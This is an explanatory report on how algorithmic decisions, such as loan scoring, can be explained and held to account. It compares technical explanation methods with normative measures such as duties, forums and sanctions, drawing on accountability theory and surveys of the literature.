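# Normative and technical approaches to explaining and accounting for algorithmic decisions

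## What explanation and accountability mean for automated decisions

Banks, employers, welfare offices and courts use computer programs to make decisions about people, or to help officials make them. A program may score a loan application, flag a benefit claim as possible fraud, or estimate how likely a defendant is to offend again. Many of these programs are built with machine learning, in which a computer fits a rule to records of past cases instead of developers writing the rule by hand. The person a decision is about is called the decision subject. If the decision goes against her, she may want to know why, and she may also want somebody to answer for it.

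Computer scientists have mostly worked on explanation, developing methods to explain a model's output, while lawyers, philosophers and regulators have mostly worked on accountability, through duties, complaint procedures and penalties. People often mistake progress on one for progress on the other, partly because both groups use words like "transparent" and "accountable" loosely.

### A rule that a person can read

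Take a lender that scores each applicant on two yes/no facts. Let I be 1 if the applicant has a high income and 0 if not, and let D be 1 if the applicant has low debt and 0 if not. The lender computes

score = 30 + 20·I + 10·D + 30·I·D

and approves anyone with 80 points or more. The last term is a bonus that only an applicant with both a high income and low debt can collect. Two yes/no facts allow four kinds of applicant, so the whole rule fits in a small table.

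| Income | Debt | I | D | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | 0 | 0 | 30 | Refused |
| Low | Low | 0 | 1 | 40 | Refused |
| High | High | 1 | 0 | 50 | Refused |
| High | Low | 1 | 1 | 90 | Approved |

Suppose an applicant has a high income and high debt. She starts with 30 points and gets 20 for her income, and the lender refuses her with a total of 50. Anyone with the table can tell her that her debt stood in the way, because with low debt she would have scored 90. For someone with a low income, the same change raises the score only from 30 to 40, which is still a refusal. So even in this toy example, the number of points that low debt adds depends on the applicant's income, with 40 for the first applicant and 10 for the second.

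An interpretable model is one simple enough for a person to follow directly. Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022), in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, list the properties that make a system easiest to interpret, drawing on guidance from the UK's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute. It helps if the system is linear, so that a change in an input always moves the output at the same rate; monotonic, so that more of an input always pushes the output the same way; and sparse, with few inputs and few interactions between them. The lender's rule is sparse and monotonic, but the bonus term alone is enough to make it nonlinear and to make the value of low debt depend on income.

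A learned model with thousands of inputs is a different kind of object, partly because of its size. Twenty yes/no facts allow more than a million different applicants, so listing every case in a table is no longer practical. A thousand facts can form 499,500 pairs, and many more triples, each of which could carry its own bonus or penalty.

The other reason is that nobody chose the numbers in a learned model. Someone at the lender could presumably say why low debt earns 10 points, but a learned model's numbers are whatever fitted the past loans best. In many models, they attach to intermediate quantities that match no everyday idea such as "debt". An engineer can print every number and rerun the calculation for any applicant to get exactly the same score, but cannot turn the printout into an equivalent rule that is short enough for a person to follow.

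### Three sources of opacity

A system is opaque when the people concerned cannot find out, or cannot understand, how it reaches its outputs. In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), Jenna Burrell traced opacity to three sources, only one of which involves difficult mathematics.

The first source of opacity is secrecy. A lender may treat its scoring rule as a trade secret, or may fear that applicants would game it. Even the simple two-fact rule above is opaque to a refused applicant if the lender keeps it secret. The second is lack of skill. If the lender publishes its program code, a programmer can understand the rule, but most applicants cannot because they don't read code. The third is the complexity of the model itself, when a learned model is too large and mathematically complex for even the people who built it to understand.

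Opacity is therefore always relative to a person, and removing one source of it may leave the others in place. A court order to disclose the model ends the secrecy but does not make the model less complex. An explanation method makes a complex model easier to understand, but it does not help the applicant if the lender declines to use it or does not share the result.

The usual technical way to explain a complex model's decision is a post-hoc explanation, which is computed after the fact for a model that is not itself readable. Two common kinds are feature attributions and counterfactual explanations. A feature attribution gives each input a number for its share in the output; SHAP and LIME are widely used methods for this. A counterfactual explanation states which changes to the inputs would have changed the decision, such as "with low debt you would have been approved".

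If the applicant accepts the decision, she may pay down her debt and apply again. This is recourse, which means changing her own circumstances to get a better decision next time. If she thinks the debt belongs to somebody with a similar name, she may instead ask the lender to reverse its refusal, which is contestation.

### Accountability as a relation

Contesting a decision requires somebody to hear the challenge, which computer science research does not cover. Most work on algorithms takes its definition of accountability from public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens wanted a way to tell whether European Union bodies were answerable to anyone, and found the word "accountability" too vague. He defines it concisely as "the obligation to explain and justify conduct", and more fully as a relation between an actor and a forum, the person or body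 to whom the actor owes an account. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum could be a court, a regulator, an auditor, or perhaps the decision subject herself.

Suppose the refused applicant complains to a financial ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints against lenders. The relation then runs through the following stages.

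1. Informing. The lender has to tell the ombudsman what it did: the score of 50, the threshold of 80, the two facts it used and where it got the debt figure. After a complaint it also has to offer its reasons.
2. Questioning. The ombudsman can press the lender on whether the debt record is right, or on why a high earner with debts should fall so far short of the threshold.
3. Judging. The ombudsman finds the refusal acceptable or finds fault with it.
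4. Consequences. The lender may have to reconsider the application or pay compensation, or may simply suffer some bad publicity.

Scholars disagree about the fourth stage. Some consider reporting and debate enough, but Bovens argues that the possibility of a sanction, even one that is never imposed, separates being held to account from handing over information at one's own convenience. He then softens "sanctions" to "consequences" because ombudsmen in many countries have no formal power to punish but still get results, sometimes by passing the matter to a body that has that power.

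*Designing Accountable Systems* (Kacianka and Pretschner, 2021) compares Bovens's definition with that of the political scientist Staffan Lindberg, for whom accountability includes the right to punish an actor for failing to give its account, but not for what the account reveals. If the lender describes a foolish scoring rule fully and truthfully, it has met Lindberg's requirement, and any penalty for the foolishness is separate from accountability. Bovens's definition includes that penalty. Kacianka and Pretschner would prefer that computer scientists not choose between the two definitions. They also report, from Maranke Wieringa's literature survey, that work on algorithmic accountability typically follows Bovens, as this report does.

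Transparency falls short of accountability under that definition, because publishing a rule does not oblige any particular body to examine it. Consulting customers before designing the rule also falls short, because Bovens treats accountability as something that happens after the conduct, although an actor who expects questions later will often behave better now. A law that forbids lenders to use certain facts is a form of control, but it creates no accountability until some forum can make a lender answer for breaking it.

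Bovens wrote about ministers and agencies, but the accountability relation he described seems to apply to private lenders without much strain. Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023), in *Accountability in artificial intelligence*, adapt it to AI by asking who answers, to whom, about what, in which field, by which standard, through what process and with what result. The standard is easy to forget, but an ombudsman who hears the applicant's complaint needs some norm about when debt is a fair ground for refusal. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, argues that a theory of accountability cannot supply that norm. Such a theory mainly serves to check conduct against norms that people have already settled.

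Two difficulties that Bovens describes also apply to automated decisions. The first is the problem of many hands. A data broker supplied the debt record, an outside firm built the model and a manager set the threshold, so each can blame the others. The usual solution is to hold the organisation to account as a single actor, so that the forum doesn't have to find the individual at fault. The second is the problem of many eyes, in which the lender answers to several forums that want different things.

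Lechterman gives an example of the second problem from outside computing. Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane found that the World Bank is remarkably accountable to the governments that authorise it but remarkably unaccountable to the people its decisions affect. Arguments about whether the Bank is "accountable" therefore cannot be settled without specifying to whom. A lender could easily be in the same position, with detailed quarterly reports to its shareholders on how many loans default but no way for the applicant with 50 points to hold it to account.

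"Accountability" is also used more loosely, as praise. In *Two Concepts of Accountability* (2010), Bovens distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a good quality an organisation displays, from accountability as a mechanism, the relation set out above. A company that promises "accountable AI" probably means the virtue. Some writers apply the word to the program itself. Lechterman cites Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, who held that an artificial agent can be accountable without being morally responsible, since people can sanction it by modifying or deleting it. In Bovens's relation, however, the actor is an official or an organisation, such as the lender. The scoring rule is part of the conduct the lender must explain, and deleting it would be one of the consequences for the lender.

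### Where the terms part company

The refused applicant shows how far apart the basic terms are.

- Transparency: the lender posts its formula and its threshold on its website, where she can look them up.
- Explanation, an account of how or why an output came about: the lender tells her that she got 50 points because her income added 20 to the starting 30 and her high debt added nothing.
- Justification, reasons that make the decision acceptable under stated norms: the lender argues that a responsible lender should not add to the debts of people who already owe a lot.
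- Accountability: the ombudsman makes the lender defend the refusal and can see to it that a bad defence costs the lender something.

She could have any one of these without the others. The explanation could be accurate even if the rule was indefensible, and philosophers disagree about whether the lender owes her an explanation or a justification. Williams and colleagues think the other terms depend on accountability, because a requirement to be transparent or explainable has little effect unless someone must answer for ignoring it. The ethicist Johnson objects that public debate dwells on algorithms and their opacity and neglects the actors, forums and shared norms that make up accountability as a social practice.

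Opacity is only one of several ethical concerns about algorithms. Brent Mittelstadt and colleagues sorted the literature into six concerns in their 2016 review *Mapping the Debate*, and Tsamados, Aggarwal and colleagues kept the same six categories when they updated it in *The Ethics of Algorithms* (2021). All six apply to the lender.

- Inconclusive evidence: people with high debt may default more often on average, but this applicant might well have repaid.
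- Inscrutable evidence: she cannot see how her data led to the score.
- Misguided evidence: the records behind the rule are wrong or lopsided.
- Unfair outcomes: refusals fall more heavily on one group than on another.
- Transformative effects: people begin to arrange their lives, and give up their privacy, to suit the score.
- Traceability: when a refusal turns out to be a mistake, nobody can establish what caused it or who is responsible.

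The first three are epistemic because they concern the quality of the evidence and what people can know from it. Unfair outcomes and transformative effects are normative because they concern what the decisions do to people. Opacity is an epistemic problem and belongs with inscrutable evidence. Traceability is both epistemic and normative, since finding the cause of a bad decision is a matter of knowledge and assigning responsibility for it is a matter of norms. A lender could therefore make real progress on opacity without settling who is responsible for a refusal.

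The proposed remedies divide similarly into technical and normative measures. A technical measure is a change to the system or a computation on it, such as a feature attribution for the refused applicant's score, or a test that feeds the model pairs of invented applicants who differ in a single fact to see whether that fact changes the decision. A normative measure is a rule, duty, convention, forum or sanction that governs what people and organisations do with an algorithm, such as a legal duty to give every refused applicant written reasons, or an ombudsman with the power to reopen a refusal. The two are often combined. A regulator's order that the lender log every score is a normative measure, and the log is a technical one. The log is of little use to the applicant unless some forum has the right to read it.

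## Are most proposed accountability measures normative?

In their 2021 review, Tsamados and colleagues grant that learned models need some technical work to become explainable, but they write that "most approaches focus on normative interventions". They give no figure for this and do not define a normative intervention. The claim is probably a fair description of the papers they read, but it is a much less reliable guide to research on accountable systems as a whole because of how they chose those papers.

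### What the claim rests on

The sentence appears in the review's section on traceability and moral responsibility. The review supports it with eight works, cited in the same paragraph and the next two: Ananny and Crawford (2018), Dignum and colleagues (2018), Reddy, Cakici and Ballestero (2019), Buhmann, Paßmann and Fieseler (2019), Malhotra, Kotwal and Dalal (2018), Vedder and Naudts (2017), Binns (2018) and Blacklaws (2018). They mostly call for public discussion, shared conventions and public scrutiny.

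Even these eight are not purely normative. Buhmann and his co-authors borrow from the principles of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists. They want organisations to take responsibility for opaque algorithms by, among other things, validating and testing them. Taking responsibility is a normative measure, while validation and testing are technical ones, so the tally depends on which a reader counts.

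The review also describes many technical measures, but in other sections. The section on opacity covers explanation software from Google and IBM, as well as tools for testing and auditing. The section on privacy covers differential privacy, a mathematical technique for sharing a dataset without exposing the individuals in it. "Most approaches" therefore refers only to the proposals in the section on responsibility, where one would expect to find norms.

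Tsamados and colleagues call some of their six ethical concerns "normative", using the word for problems, whereas the claim about accountability uses it for remedies. A problem and its remedy need not be of the same kind. For example, a lender might fix an unfair outcome, which is a normative concern, by retraining its model, which is a technical measure.

### How the review chose its papers

Tsamados and colleagues searched four databases (Scopus, Web of Science, PhilPapers and Google Scholar) for English-language work published between November 2016 and March 2020. They paired words for an algorithm with words such as "ethics", "fairness", "accountability" and "transparency", and found 4,891 unique papers. After reading titles and abstracts, they selected 180 for full review and rejected 62 as off-topic, leaving 118. They then added 37 articles and books, partly from the bibliographies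 of the 118, for information such as technical details and examples of tools.

A footnote to the figure of 4,891 says that many of the papers were purely technical, especially those found by searching for "discrimination" and for "transparency" and its near-synonyms. The review does not say how many were technical, or how many of those were among the 4,711 papers excluded at the first step. Even a small fraction of the excluded papers could change the balance between normative and technical proposals. If one in forty had proposed a technical way to make systems accountable, there would be about 118 such papers, as many as the review's final set contains.

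Many of the discarded papers were presumably irrelevant. The keyword "discrimination" returned the most hits in both Scopus and Web of Science, and in machine learning it can simply mean telling two categories apart. But some technical work bears directly on accountability without discussing ethics. For example, one method in Ferrara's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, trains a second model to guess a person's protected characteristic, such as gender, using only the explanations of the first model's decisions. If the guesses are more accurate than chance, the first model treats the groups differently, even if it approves both at the same rate. An ombudsman could use that result, but someone screening abstracts for an ethics review might well exclude the thesis.

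### Surveys that found a technical skew

Jessica Morley and Luciano Floridi, who co-wrote the 2021 review, had already worked on a survey that reached the opposite result. In *From What to How*, Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019) looked for tools to help developers put ethical principles into practice. They screened more than 1,000 search results for relevance, use across industries and whether a developer could act on them, and reviewed 425 sources. They then sorted the tools into a grid of five principles by seven stages of development, from the business case to monitoring.

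The tools clustered in a few parts of the grid, with the most for post-hoc explanation at the testing stage and almost none for deployment, when a system goes live and starts to affect people. Morley and colleagues offer two reasons. Interpreting a model's decision looks like a tractable mathematical problem, so it attracts people who want a technical fix. Explicability, their term for being both explainable and accountable, also seems to serve the other four principles, so a tool for it looks especially useful. They doubt that the available tools achieve this, and think the tools may be necessary but are not sufficient.

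The survey of tools for developers found mostly explanation methods, while the survey of accountability proposals in the ethics literature found mostly norms. These findings do not strictly contradict each other, since the surveys covered different material. The surveys also share some authors, which makes it hard to attribute the difference to the reviewers' outlook.

Ethics guidelines show a different mixture. In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2019) compared 21 major guidelines from governments, companies and researchers. Accountability, privacy and fairness each appeared in 17 of them. He was struck that the values mentioned most often were those for which technical fixes existed or seemed possible. He counts accountability among these, but the technical work he has in mind is explainable AI. Under Bovens's definition, that work could supply part of an account, but it would not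 establish who receives it.

Hagendorff's evidence does not refute the claim about normative interventions, because guidelines are normative measures. It suggests that people were writing norms about values they expected engineers to implement. Only two of the 21 guidelines contained any real technical explanation of how to do so. Few discussed institutional measures either, with four covering certification of AI products and two covering protection for whistleblowers.

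Wieringa's *What to account for when accounting for algorithms* (2020) is the survey closest to the subject. She collected 242 English-language articles on algorithmic accountability from 2008 to 2018 and focused on 93 core ones. She arranged them under five headings taken from Bovens: the actor, the forum, the relationship between them, the content and criteria of the account, and the consequences. She separates actors who specify a system from those who build it and those who use it, because each can answer for different choices.

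Wieringa's review includes methods for explaining models, but most of it concerns people and organisations. This is partly because explanation methods fit naturally under its heading for the content of an account, while few computational methods fit under the actor, the forum or the consequences. Wieringa did not count normative and technical proposals, so the review cannot confirm that most are normative, but it shows how much the answer depends on how accountability is defined.

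### Later counts

These surveys all describe work from 2020 or earlier. No survey published in 2025 or 2026 appears to count how many accountability proposals are normative and how many are technical, though several recent reviews include related counts.

Nguyen, Lins and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling the Nuances of AI Accountability*, began with 880 search results and analysed 67 articles. They excluded articles that proposed technical implementations of an accountable system, which they judged not to deal with the dimensions of accountability. Their sample therefore cannot show how common technical proposals are, but it does show what the rest of the literature focuses on. They coded 584 passages, and 182 of them, in 51 articles, concerned who should be accountable. Only 27 of the 67 articles mentioned the forum, and 24 mentioned sanctions. Another 159 passages described things that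 make accountability easier, but this group combines outside audits with logging and explainability. A count of normative measures would have to separate the audits from the other two.

Reviews of these tools tend to find that most are technical. *The rise of checkbox AI ethics* (Kijewski, Ronchi and Vayena, 2024) examined 17 earlier reviews of practical approaches to AI ethics. One of them, by Wong, Madaio and Merrill, found that most ethics toolkits were technical in design and function, even though the work they were meant to support is only partly technical. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) catalogued 390 tools for auditing AI, counting frameworks and written standards as tools. It found many for evaluating systems and for setting and managing standards, but only 45 for discovering harms, and few for communicating an audit's results or pressing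 for change afterwards.

Counting every ethics guideline as an accountability measure would make the normative side look stronger than it is. Kijewski and colleagues cite an analysis by AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group, which found practical enforcement mechanisms in only ten of more than 160 guidelines. In Bovens's terms, most of these documents set standards for conduct without attaching consequences.

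Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) made the closest recent count in *Measuring What Matters*, extracting 791 measures from 257 computing papers. By "measure" they mean a measurement, such as a comparison of approval rates between two groups, not a remedy. Fairness had 367 measures, transparency 167, privacy 112 and trust 84. The other seven principles, including responsibility, had 79 between them. The count doesn't cover norms, since all the papers come from computing. It does suggest that even computer scientists rarely try to quantify responsibility, the listed principle closest to accountability. But they also rarely measure dignity or sustainability, so the gap may simply reflect a preference for what is easy to measure.

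According to *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the Canadian government's public register of AI systems, organisations often put accountability into practice through explainable models, documentation, audits and reporting standards, while scholars increasingly treat it as a question of governance. That would fit a gap between what academics propose and what organisations do, but the paper is summarising the literature here and does not count the proposals of each kind.

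### Three possible explanations

If the ethics literature does favour norms, one possible reason is that accountability requires them. Software can help a lender tell an ombudsman what it did, but it cannot give the ombudsman the right to ask or make the lender pay compensation, so any complete proposal would have to include a norm. If this is the whole explanation, the finding is nearly true by definition and is not evidence that technical explanations are unimportant.

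Another possible reason is who writes the papers. Nguyen and colleagues report that computer scientists mainly propose technical frameworks, legal scholars analyse and compare legal frameworks, and information systems researchers study how being held accountable affects people's behaviour. A review that selects papers on ethics will therefore include fewer of the computer scientists' proposals. However, *No One to Blame* (2026), a review of 15 papers on why accountability for AI fails, lists two papers by Chan and colleagues under computer science and classes both as conceptual work.

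Another possible reason authors turn to norms is that the tools fall short. Tsamados and colleagues hint at this by opening their discussion of responsibility with the technical limitations of machine learning, which they say create a need for new approaches. The auditors whom Ojewale and colleagues interviewed often had to adapt tools or build their own. *LAAF* (2026), a review of accountability for applications built on language models, names four qualities that no existing instrument can assess, including whether human review meaningfully alters a system's outputs and whether incidents lead to recorded changes. But these are facts about how organisations behave, so the instruments may be missing as much because of the nature of accountability as because the technology is immature.

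The explanations predict different patterns, so they can be told apart. Comparing lawyers and computer scientists who use the same definition of accountability would help, as would following one field as its tools improve.

| Main reason for the pattern | Lawyers and computer scientists with the same definition | One field, as its tools improve |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of accountability | Both propose mostly norms | Little change |
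| Disciplines of the authors | Lawyers propose norms, computer scientists propose tools | Little change |
| Limits of the tools | Both propose mostly norms | Technical proposals become more common |

Existing surveys cannot fill in this table because they differ in search terms, definitions and dates all at once. For now, differences between disciplines seem to best explain why the surveys disagree, since each survey's result closely follows the literature it searched. These differences are less able to explain why responsibility gets so little attention within computing itself.

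To test this properly, researchers would need to run the same search across law, computer science, public administration and ethics, and have two people independently classify each proposed measure as normative, technical or both. They would also need to record each paper's date, its authors' disciplines, its definition of accountability and any reason it gives for the choice of measure. The OECD's catalogue of tools could be a second sample. According to Kijewski and colleagues, it had 703 entries in March 2024, and it includes procedural and educational tools as well as technical ones.

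The definition of accountability would be the hardest thing to record. Nguyen and colleagues cite a review by Kempton and colleagues in which almost half of the papers used the word without defining it. The category "both" might also be the largest, since so many proposals combine normative and technical approaches.

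## The case for norms and institutions

Writers who favour normative measures rarely deny that explanations are useful. They argue that even if a lender knew exactly how its model arrived at a refusal, nobody might have to answer for it. Perhaps too many companies had a part in the refusal, none of them really controlled the model, or the lender did control it and is using the software as an excuse.

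### Many hands

Helen Nissenbaum, in *Accountability in a computerized society* (1996), named four barriers to accountability that computers create. The best known is the problem of many hands, familiar from Bovens, in which each contributor to a system can blame the others. The other three are that developers excuse errors as unavoidable "bugs", people blame the computer itself, and software firms own their products while disclaiming liability for them in the licence terms. Nissenbaum took her idea of blame from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who held that a person is to blame for a harm if their action caused it and was faulty.

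In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, revisited the four barriers and concluded that machine learning has raised them. One group turns a vague aim into a task that a computer can learn. Other groups choose the type of model, train many versions, pick the one that does best on some measure and watch how it performs in use. At a lender, somebody early in this chain might define a bad borrower as one who misses two payments in a year. If that definition is unfair to people with irregular wages, the unfairness will affect every later stage without showing up as a mistake in the code.

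Many developers also build on a model that a large company trained for general use, such as the language model BERT. Many people contributed to that model too, so the problem of many hands arises again within it. If the model disadvantages some group in a use its makers never described, the makers may be partly to blame for leaving its proper use vague, and the firm that adopted it may be to blame for not checking.

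Cooper and colleagues think engineers can trace harms of this kind, but tracing a harm only identifies its cause, and blaming someone also requires showing that they were at fault. In their example, a program for detecting skin cancer is 94% accurate in tests. Its developers can dismiss any single wrong diagnosis as one of the expected 6%, and if accuracy later falls, they can call that a bug. Whether the fall was bad luck or negligence depends on what a competent developer would have done to prevent it, and nobody can settle that without a standard of care, an agreed level of diligence for the work. As debugging tools improve and norms become stricter, errors that were once unavoidable can come to count as careless.

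### A machine that nobody controls

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), thought that learning machines created a problem that would remain even if only one company were involved. In his view, we can fairly hold someone responsible only if she has enough control, meaning that she knows the relevant facts and can choose freely among alternatives. With ordinary products, the instructions determine who has control. Someone who burns down his house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because users don't expect candles to explode.

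A machine that keeps learning after it is sold does not fit this arrangement. One of Matthias's examples is an office lift that adapts to the traffic in its building and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings by trial and error, which inevitably produces errors. In such cases, Matthias wrote, "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them. He thought it unrealistic to give up such machines, so society would face a gap that traditional concepts of responsibility could not bridge. A post-hoc explanation would not bridge it either, because finding out later why the lift did not come gives nobody control over it at the time.

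The argument fits a lender less well. A lender that trains its model once, tests it on past loans and then does not change it cannot foresee every score, but it knows roughly how often the model is wrong and has chosen to use it anyway. Matthias conceded in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such a lift without a proper warning. He set this aside as a different point, but it might well be the main one for an ombudsman.

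Johnson (2022), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, reports that discussion of the gap has largely given way to practical attempts at accountability. Matthias seems to have moved towards questions of power. In an interview with The Irish Times (2023), he argued that closing the gap requires confronting the largest technology firms, including Google and Apple, and people wealthy enough to disregard the rules.

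### Agency laundering

Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019), leave open whether responsibility gaps exist, but they point out that a company can claim one to avoid giving an account. Suppose a manufacturer sells a learning robot toy without fully testing whether it could knock over a toddler. When a child gets hurt, the manufacturer says the learning process was too opaque for anyone to have anticipated the injury. Rubel and colleagues call this agency laundering, by analogy with money laundering. A person or company launders agency by obscuring their own responsibility behind a technology or process, so that others can no longer effectively demand an account.

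People can deflect responsibility for a decision without using a computer. A head of department who wants to abolish a subject can appoint a committee whose members she knows will vote against it, then tell the subject's supporters that the committee decided.

The main example is Facebook. In 2017, reporters at the news organisation ProPublica used Facebook's automated system to buy an advertisement and found they could aim it at a category of users called "Jew hater". The system reported that the category, with just over 2,200 members, was too small for an effective purchase and suggested adding others, including "Second Amendment". ProPublica chose further antisemitic categories, and Facebook approved the advertisement with minor changes. Rubel and colleagues set five conditions for agency laundering and argue that Facebook met all of them.

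1. The company is morally responsible for some area of activity, in this case the targeted advertising on its platform.
2. It gives a process some causal part in that area. Facebook let algorithms derive categories from users' profiles and suggest compatible ones to advertisers.
3. It credits the process with morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability. By selling advertisements on these categories without human oversight, Facebook implied that the categories were relevant and appropriate.
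4. It thereby obscures how far it caused the results itself.
5. As a result, it fails to give an adequate account of events for which it is responsible.

Facebook explained that algorithms had created the categories from what users had entered, and its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, said the company "never intended or anticipated this functionality being used this way". Rubel and colleagues accept that Sandberg was telling the truth, and the technical explanation was presumably accurate too. Neither statement explained why the company had built a system that sold advertising with so little supervision, which saved it the cost of employing people to check. The case is a problem for the view that better explanations produce accountability, because Facebook correctly explained the algorithm instead of justifying its own decisions about the system.

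Rubel and colleagues agree that the users who typed the slurs did wrong, as did any advertiser who wanted to reach them, but deny that this has much bearing on Facebook's own responsibility. Facebook's promise to deal with the problem doesn't excuse it either, since the promise shows that the problem was within its control. It also doesn't matter to them whether Facebook knew about the categories or was merely negligent, because a company can launder whatever degree of responsibility it has. They do expect people to dispute their claim that Facebook has a specific duty to stop its platform from making it easy for racists to find an audience.

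The concept of laundering would be of little use if it applied to every company that relies on software. Rubel and colleagues test it on two kinds of message Uber sends its drivers. When the app tells a driver that she is close to her earnings goal, Uber is openly encouraging her to keep working, so this is not laundering. When the app predicts higher "surge" fares in an area, enough drivers may go there that the higher fares disappear. Uber then attributes the price to the market, although Uber designed the fares, made the prediction and used it to attract the drivers.

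A rule can make it harder to launder responsibility through an algorithm. In the case of Eric Loomis, a Wisconsin judge referred to a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending, before passing a sentence in the maximum range. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence but required judges to support any use of such scores with independent factors, and barred them from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Rubel and colleagues think this keeps responsibility with the judge, but they also admit that the judge might have supplied his own reasons for a conclusion the score had suggested. A court can require independent reasons, but it is much harder to check whether those reasons affected the decision.

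### What the proposals ask, and of whom

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford propose, in Tsamados and colleagues' summary, that companies providing algorithms should at the very least facilitate public discussion of their technology. Ananny and Crawford doubt that seeing inside a system is enough, partly because the system keeps changing. Google continuously revises its main search algorithm, so people affected by it would have to monitor it constantly to stay informed, which is impossible for most of them. Similarly, if a lender published its formula every week, an applicant who was refused a loan would still have to work out which version had applied to her. Disclosure can also overwhelm people with information and leave them understanding less.

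A company can take part in public discussion and then carry on as before. Reuben Binns asks more of the organisations that make the decisions. He relies on public reason, the idea in political philosophy that people who impose rules on others should justify those rules on grounds that the others could all reasonably accept. According to Tsamados and colleagues, Binns wants a publicly shared framework under which algorithmic decisions would have to withstand the same level of public scrutiny as human ones. If a loan officer could not defend rejecting an applicant because of where she buys her groceries, a lender could not defend a model that did so, however well the pattern predicted default. The framework would also supply the standards an ombudsman needs to judge an account. But people would still have to agree on it, and Binns recognises that government and business have different processes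 for assigning responsibility.

Alexander Buhmann, Johannes Paßmann and Christian Fieseler focus on the organisation that uses the algorithm and would not accept opacity as an excuse. One of the Association for Computing Machinery's principles, which Johnson quotes, makes institutions responsible for their algorithms' decisions "even if it is not feasible to explain in detail" how the algorithms reach them. The organisation would have to know which algorithms it has, as well as test them. Holding organisations responsible for opaque algorithms also changes their incentives. Kirsten Martin, whom Tsamados and colleagues also cite, warns that companies might otherwise develop complex systems precisely to avoid responsibility.

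Lechterman argues that an AI system that escapes the control of its designers and operators cannot realistically be accountable to anyone else, which could count against this position. The lender could be responsible on paper for a model it can neither understand nor correct. Buhmann and his co-authors can reply that testing does not require full understanding. A lender can find out that its model refuses too many nurses without knowing which of the model's internal numbers cause this, and it can always stop using the model. But this normative proposal then depends on technical measures, such as testing, to work.

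Buhmann and his co-authors also want organisations to discuss their algorithms with the people concerned in "interactive and discursive fora and processes". Critics worry about what Luciano Floridi calls "ethics bluewashing", taking superficial measures "in order to appear more digitally ethical than one is". A company can also close a forum it has set up. Tsamados and colleagues cite the independent review panel at DeepMind Health, the medical arm of an AI company owned by Google. The panel had unfettered access to the company until Google halted the arrangement in 2019. The natural remedy is a forum that the company did not create and cannot dissolve, such as a regulator or an ombudsman. This too has limits, because a company facing strict laws may develop or test a product in a country with weaker ones and then bring the results home, which Floridi calls "ethics dumping".

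Ethical principles have a similar weakness. In *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019), Brent Mittelstadt compared AI development with medicine, where broad principles have had real influence. He argued that AI development lacks medicine's common aims and duties to patients, its professional history, its proven methods of turning principles into practice, and its strong legal and professional accountability. This is a serious objection to guidelines, few of which have any means of enforcement. But most of what Mittelstadt finds missing consists of norms and institutions, so his argument gives little reason to replace norms with explanation methods.

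Johnson describes what filling that gap might involve. She agrees with Bovens that accountability centres on an actor and a forum, but prefers to call it a social practice. People have to develop it over time, and they may disagree about who owes whom an explanation. Her model is the investigation of a bridge collapse. If investigators find that a beam failed, they can ask whether the manufacturer made it badly, the engineers specified the wrong dimensions, the builders installed it wrongly or somebody let too much weight onto the bridge. Each question refers to an established norm for a particular job.

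Designers of algorithms have few such norms for choosing data, weighting inputs or deciding when a model is accurate enough. Johnson thinks the people who use algorithms need even more attention. An ombudsman investigating a debt recorded against the wrong person would want to know how closely two names must match before a data supplier may treat them as the same person, and there may be no accepted answer.

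Johnson asks society to decide who the actors and forums should be, which norms should apply, where the practice should take place and what sanctions should follow. She rules out algorithms as actors because they cannot have obligations, respond to interrogation or face consequences. The people who design and use algorithms can, and holding these people to account is meant to constrain their power.

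Johnson is more hopeful about half-hearted compliance than the critics of bluewashing are. A company that activists accuse of pollution may respond with a report on its charitable work. She thinks even this evasive response reinforces the idea that the activists are entitled to an answer. That may be true of some companies, but a polished report can also persuade the public that no further questions are needed. Johnson concedes that algorithmic accountability is still "in the making", so she can describe what people would need to build but cannot yet cite much that works.

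### Responsibility without fault

In *Faultless responsibility*, Floridi (2016) makes the more radical proposal of holding everyone who helped cause a harm fully responsible for it, even if they did nothing wrong. He is concerned with good or bad results of actions that are each morally neutral. Suppose Alice means to cause *a*, Bob means to cause *b*, and *a* and *b* together cause *C*. It does not follow that Alice and Bob meant to cause *C*. Under an ethics based only on intentions, nobody is therefore responsible for *C*, however bad it is. Floridi would instead start by asking whether *C* left the affected person or system worse off.

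A lender might buy debt records from a data supplier and scoring software from a vendor. An applicant with a high income and low debt should get 90 points under the two-fact scoring rule, but the supplier has confused her with someone who owes a lot, so she scores only 50 and the lender refuses her. Each company followed a practice that looks harmless by itself.

| Agent | What it did | What it could change |
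|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Matched debts to people by name and date of birth | Check addresses as well |
| Software vendor | Wrote software that treats every debt record as correct | Flag doubtful matches |
| Lender | Refused everyone below 80 points automatically | Ask applicants about their debts before refusing them |

Floridi's procedure has five steps.

1. Identify the bad result. Here it is the refusal of a creditworthy applicant because of another person's debts.
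2. Identify the network of agents that caused it, which consists of the supplier, the vendor and the lender.
3. Make each of them, by default, equally and maximally responsible. The supplier does not get a third of the responsibility; all three get the whole of it.
4. Correct the result, for instance through the changes in the table.
5. Repeat the process until the result is acceptable. If mistaken refusals continue after the supplier starts checking addresses, responsibility returns to all three.

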